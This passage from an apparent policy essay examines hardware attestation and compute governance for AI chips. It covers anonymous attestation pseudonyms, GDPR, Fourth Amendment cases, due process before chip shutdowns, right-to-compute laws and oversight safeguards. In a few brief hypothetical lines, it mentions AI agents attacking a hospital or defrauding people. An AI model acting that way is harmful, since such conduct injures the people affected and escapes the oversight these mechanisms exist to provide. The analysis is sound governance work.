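The first trusted-computing design tried to protect privacy with an intermediary. A chip would prove its identity to a "privacy certificate authority", which would issue it a certificate under a new name. However, the authority could match the new name to the chip's original identity and might share that information with a verifier.

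Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, removed the need to trust the intermediary. Their scheme, which the Trusted Computing Group adopted, works roughly as follows:

1. The chip creates a secret number and proves to an issuer, such as its manufacturer, that it is a genuine chip. The issuer knows which chip it is dealing with at this stage.
2. The issuer gives the chip a signed credential for the secret number without seeing the number.
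3. A verifier later asks the chip for a report. The chip signs the report and proves, with a zero-knowledge proof, that it holds a valid credential. It reveals neither the credential nor the secret.
4. The chip also sends a pseudonym, which it calculates from its secret and a "base" number.
5. The verifier checks the proof and makes sure that the pseudonym does not come from a secret that someone has stolen and published.

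The verifier learns that some genuine chip signed the report, but not which one. Even if the issuer and verifier pool their records, they should not be able to identify the chip.

The pseudonym controls whether anyone can link two reports:

pseudonym = base^secret mod *p*

Here *p* is a large prime number, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by it. For example, suppose *p* is 23 and the chip's secret is 6. A bank that uses base 5 sees the pseudonym 8, because 5⁶ is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8. An insurer that uses base 7 sees the pseudonym 4. The bank can recognise the chip when it returns, but the bank and the insurer cannot match their records. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret, so the original scheme uses primes hundreds of digits long. If the chip picks a new random base each time, even the same verifier cannot link two reports.

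The mathematics does not guarantee a safe design. Smyth and his colleagues found a flaw in the original scheme that let someone break its privacy just by observing the messages. They published a corrected version and showed that it met their definition of privacy, though only in a simplified model of the cryptography.

Anonymous attestation could serve some kinds of AI oversight. For example, a regulator that wants to confirm that a company's 10,000 chips run approved firmware could set one base for June and a different one for July. Each chip would have a single pseudonym in June, so the regulator could count 10,000 different pseudonyms, and the company could not pass off one chip as two. Every pseudonym would change in July, so the regulator could not track any chip from one month to the next.

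If only 9,960 of 10,000 expected pseudonyms appeared, the regulator could not tell which 40 chips were missing or who had bought them. Finding a smuggled chip requires tracing that particular chip, which the pseudonym scheme is designed to prevent. Stolen keys pose a similar problem, because a verifier can recognise a stolen key only if it has a copy, and a careful thief would not publish one.

Brickell and his co-authors describe their scheme as a type of group signature that nobody can "open". In an ordinary group signature, whoever holds an opening key can identify the signer. As a compromise, designers could use an ordinary group signature and have a court hold the key, using it only when a chip goes missing or an agent defrauds someone. But if the key leaked, whoever obtained it could identify the chip behind every past report. Nvidia's GPU attestation currently offers neither kind of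 protection, because each report contains the GPU's unique identifier.

### When device data are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable living person. It does not protect companies as such, so a report about a GPU in a company's data centre usually falls outside it.

The same number can be personal data for one holder and not for another. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a visitor's internet address was personal data for a website that could legally obtain the visitor's name through the internet provider. In a 2023 case involving the lorry maker Scania, the court applied similar reasoning to vehicle identification numbers, ruling that they are personal data for anyone with reasonable means of linking them to a person.

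The vehicle rule would probably also apply to a robot's code. The code would be personal data for a manufacturer that has the owner's account, but perhaps not for a passer-by who sees the code but cannot look up the owner. The identifier of a GPU in a student's own workstation could also be personal data.

Anyone who holds personal data must have a legal basis for using the data, state the purpose, and keep the data no longer than that purpose requires. A government could still require chip reports, because a legal obligation can serve as the legal basis. But the law imposing that obligation would have to be proportionate, and a manufacturer that collected location reports for export control could not freely reuse them for marketing. A separate EU privacy law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires a user's consent before anyone reads information stored on the user's connected device,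 unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user requested.

### Searches and the drone ruling

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The closest precedent for compulsory device identification is probably *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), in which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a Federal Aviation Administration rule on drones. The rule requires most drones to broadcast an identifier and the positions of the drone and its control station by radio. Tyler Brennan, a drone user, had argued that the rule amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant.

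The court disagreed. Drones fly in the open air, where others can see them, so a pilot generally has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a drone's location during a flight. The broadcast also leaves out the pilot's name. Brennan had challenged the rule as a whole, so the court left for later cases any disputes about particular uses, such as police storing months of broadcasts to reconstruct a pilot's movements.

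Location reporting would be much harder to defend if it came from a robot inside a home. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that using a hidden radio beacon to monitor an object inside a private home was a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone-location records, even though a phone company holds them. A stationary AI chip in a warehouse reveals far less about anyone's private life, so its owner would have a weaker privacy claim.

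The Fourth Amendment also gives businesses some protection. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to seek neutral review before complying. A cloud company could make a similar argument about its customer records. But foreigners abroad generally cannot rely on the Fourth Amendment, so it would do little for most of the companies covered by the Chip Security Act.

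The amendment does not restrict companies acting on their own, either. If Nvidia collects location data for commercial reasons, its customers have to rely on their contracts and ordinary privacy law. If the government requires or strongly encourages the collection, courts may treat the company as the government's agent, and the amendment could then apply.

### Notice and appeal before a shutdown

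The US government must generally give people notice and a hearing before it takes their property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. The government can sometimes seize property before a hearing if the matter is urgent. The Supreme Court allowed this for a yacht in 1974 because the owner could sail it away, but in 1993 it required a hearing before the seizure of a house because there was no such risk.

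A chip suspected of being in the wrong country is an intermediate case. The owner might move it after a warning, but the chip does not become more harmful during a week of argument. If an agent running on the chip is attacking a hospital, however, the authority has good reason to act before holding a hearing.

Courts could well treat a refusal to renew an operating licence as taking something from the owner, even if the regulator claimed otherwise, since the owner's machines would stop either way. The length of the licence then affects whether the owner can appeal in time. If an owner renews a seven-day licence every day, a refusal leaves at least six days in which a tribunal could hear an appeal. With a one-day licence, the chip might stop within 12 hours, before most owners could find a lawyer. A regulator that wanted very short licences would therefore need an emergency tribunal or a rule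 that chips keep running during an appeal, except where there is immediate danger.

The US export-control statute exempts Commerce Department decisions from much of the judicial review that other agencies face. If Congress added a shutdown power to the statute without changing the exemption, an owner challenging a shutdown might have to rely mainly on constitutional claims, which are harder to win.

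### The "right to compute"

Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. The state government may restrict that ability only when doing so is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. The law also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk-management policy. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws, has since promoted a version for other states.

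Such laws would have the most effect on state operating licences, which directly restrict the use of a chip. They would probably have less effect on a rule that only requires a chip to prove its identity, since the owner can still use the chip for anything lawful. They cannot block a valid federal requirement, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Montana's law limits government actions, so it would not stop Nvidia from making its monitoring software a condition of sale.

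### Who carries the burden

Cloud companies already record much of what a regulator might want. According to Ansari, they track each customer's chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. The new burden would be checking who customers are, including a firm's real owners, key staff and stated purpose. A customer could avoid scrutiny by splitting work among several companies, so regulators would be tempted to pool the companies' records, which would create the kind of combined record that privacy groups fear. Under a less intrusive proposal that Ansari cites, each company would count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

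A researcher who rents GPUs has less power to object. Someone studying how to break a model's safeguards may have to describe the project to a company that competes with the model's developer, and an automatic monitor may flag the work as suspicious. A large laboratory can hire staff to answer questions, while a doctoral student might choose a different topic. Nobody would record that loss, so officials could easily overlook it when they weigh the harms of a rule.

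Repair and safety data from a home robot can help its owner, but may also reveal when people are home, which rooms they use and how they live. The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, and manufacturers need a contract with the user to use non-personal data. This gives owners some control, though many will accept the contract without reading it.

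A bystander has not signed any agreement about the robot and can't switch it off. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption for purely household activities in the GDPR's predecessor did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. The owner of a robot that films people on the pavement could therefore have legal duties to them. A visible identifier, like a number plate, would let bystanders specify which robot they are complaining about. The fairest arrangement is probably a public number with a private register, so that a victim could ask an official to trace the owner but strangers could not look the owner up themselves.

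### How a narrow system could widen

The US government created Social Security numbers in 1936 to record workers' earnings. Banks, employers and hospitals later found them convenient for identifying people because everyone already had one, which is why Steinhardt's comparison was effective.

Anderson expected the uses of trusted computing to expand one step at a time. The police might start with a court order against an image of child abuse, which few people would oppose. Once the mechanism existed, it could then be used for political censorship. The GNU Project's *Can You Trust Your Computer?* adds that a company can send an update that changes the terms after users depend on its product.

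AI chips could follow a similar path without anyone acting in bad faith. O'Gara and his co-authors mostly want to monitor only the highest-risk chips, but they accept that the rules may have to cover cheaper hardware as it becomes able to train dangerous models. They also suggest that manufacturers could use the mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for example by stopping customers from training AI on cheaper gaming GPUs. They present this as a benefit to the companies, but it is close to the commercial control Schoen warned about. In Congress, Foster plans to follow the location bill with a licensing bill.

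The uses of hardware identity and control mechanisms do not inevitably widen. Intel withdrew its processor serial number, and the Clipper Chip failed. But in both cases opponents acted before the technology was widespread. A new use is harder to resist once the mechanism is in every chip, because manufacturers have already paid for it and the new use may need only a software update.

### Testing the safeguards

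Covering only data-centre chips is the strongest protection for ordinary owners because it keeps the controls out of homes, which also answers most of the trusted-computing objection. But if the law defined those chips by a fixed speed, it would eventually cover consumer chips too. If a gaming GPU had a quarter of the regulated speed and new models doubled in speed every two and a half years, gaming GPUs would reach the limit in five years. To prevent this, a law could exclude consumer products by name and require a new vote to include them. Covering only data-centre chips also doesn't protect people whose conversations run on those chips, so it needs a separate ban on reading content.

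**Collecting the minimum** protects people even if the regulator later becomes hostile or careless, because nobody can steal or misuse data that do not exist. To enforce an export rule, a location service could record that a chip passed the test for its permitted region and delete the timing measurements. It could also use a different pseudonym for each purpose, so that the tax office could not match its records with the export office's. However, an owner who wants to challenge a false alarm may need the deleted details. A sensible compromise would be to keep them for a month after a failed check and delete them immediately after a successful one.

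**Judicial authorisation** suits rare and intrusive steps, such as identifying an anonymous chip, reading an agent's logs or shutting down a company's machines. A judge cannot review millions of daily location checks individually, and might approve them all in a single order. In 2013 newspapers published a secret order of this kind, in which the US surveillance court made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records every day. An order should therefore name particular devices or suspects and let the owner contest it, at least afterwards. Foreign owners would still have to argue their case in an American court.

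**Independent audits** can catch misuse that owners cannot see. The auditors would compare each search of the register with the authorisation for it, using logs that officials could not secretly edit. They should also test the technology, since Smyth and his colleagues found their flaw in a scheme that a standards body had already adopted. O'Gara and his co-authors recommend publishing how the mechanism works, protecting whistleblowers and reviewing the rules at least once a year. However, an audit can only expose breaches of the rules, so a system used for broad surveillance will pass if the law permits that use.

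**Expiry dates** force legislators to reconsider a law, though they often renew it. Congress set the Patriot Act provision behind the Verizon order to expire in 2005, then extended it repeatedly before letting it lapse in 2020. With hardware, the mechanism remains in the chips even after the law expires, where a later government could use it. The chips' firmware could instead stop reporting on the expiry date unless the owner installed a new version. Owners who opposed renewal would then have some power to refuse, and a regulator trying to catch smugglers would be reluctant to give them that power.
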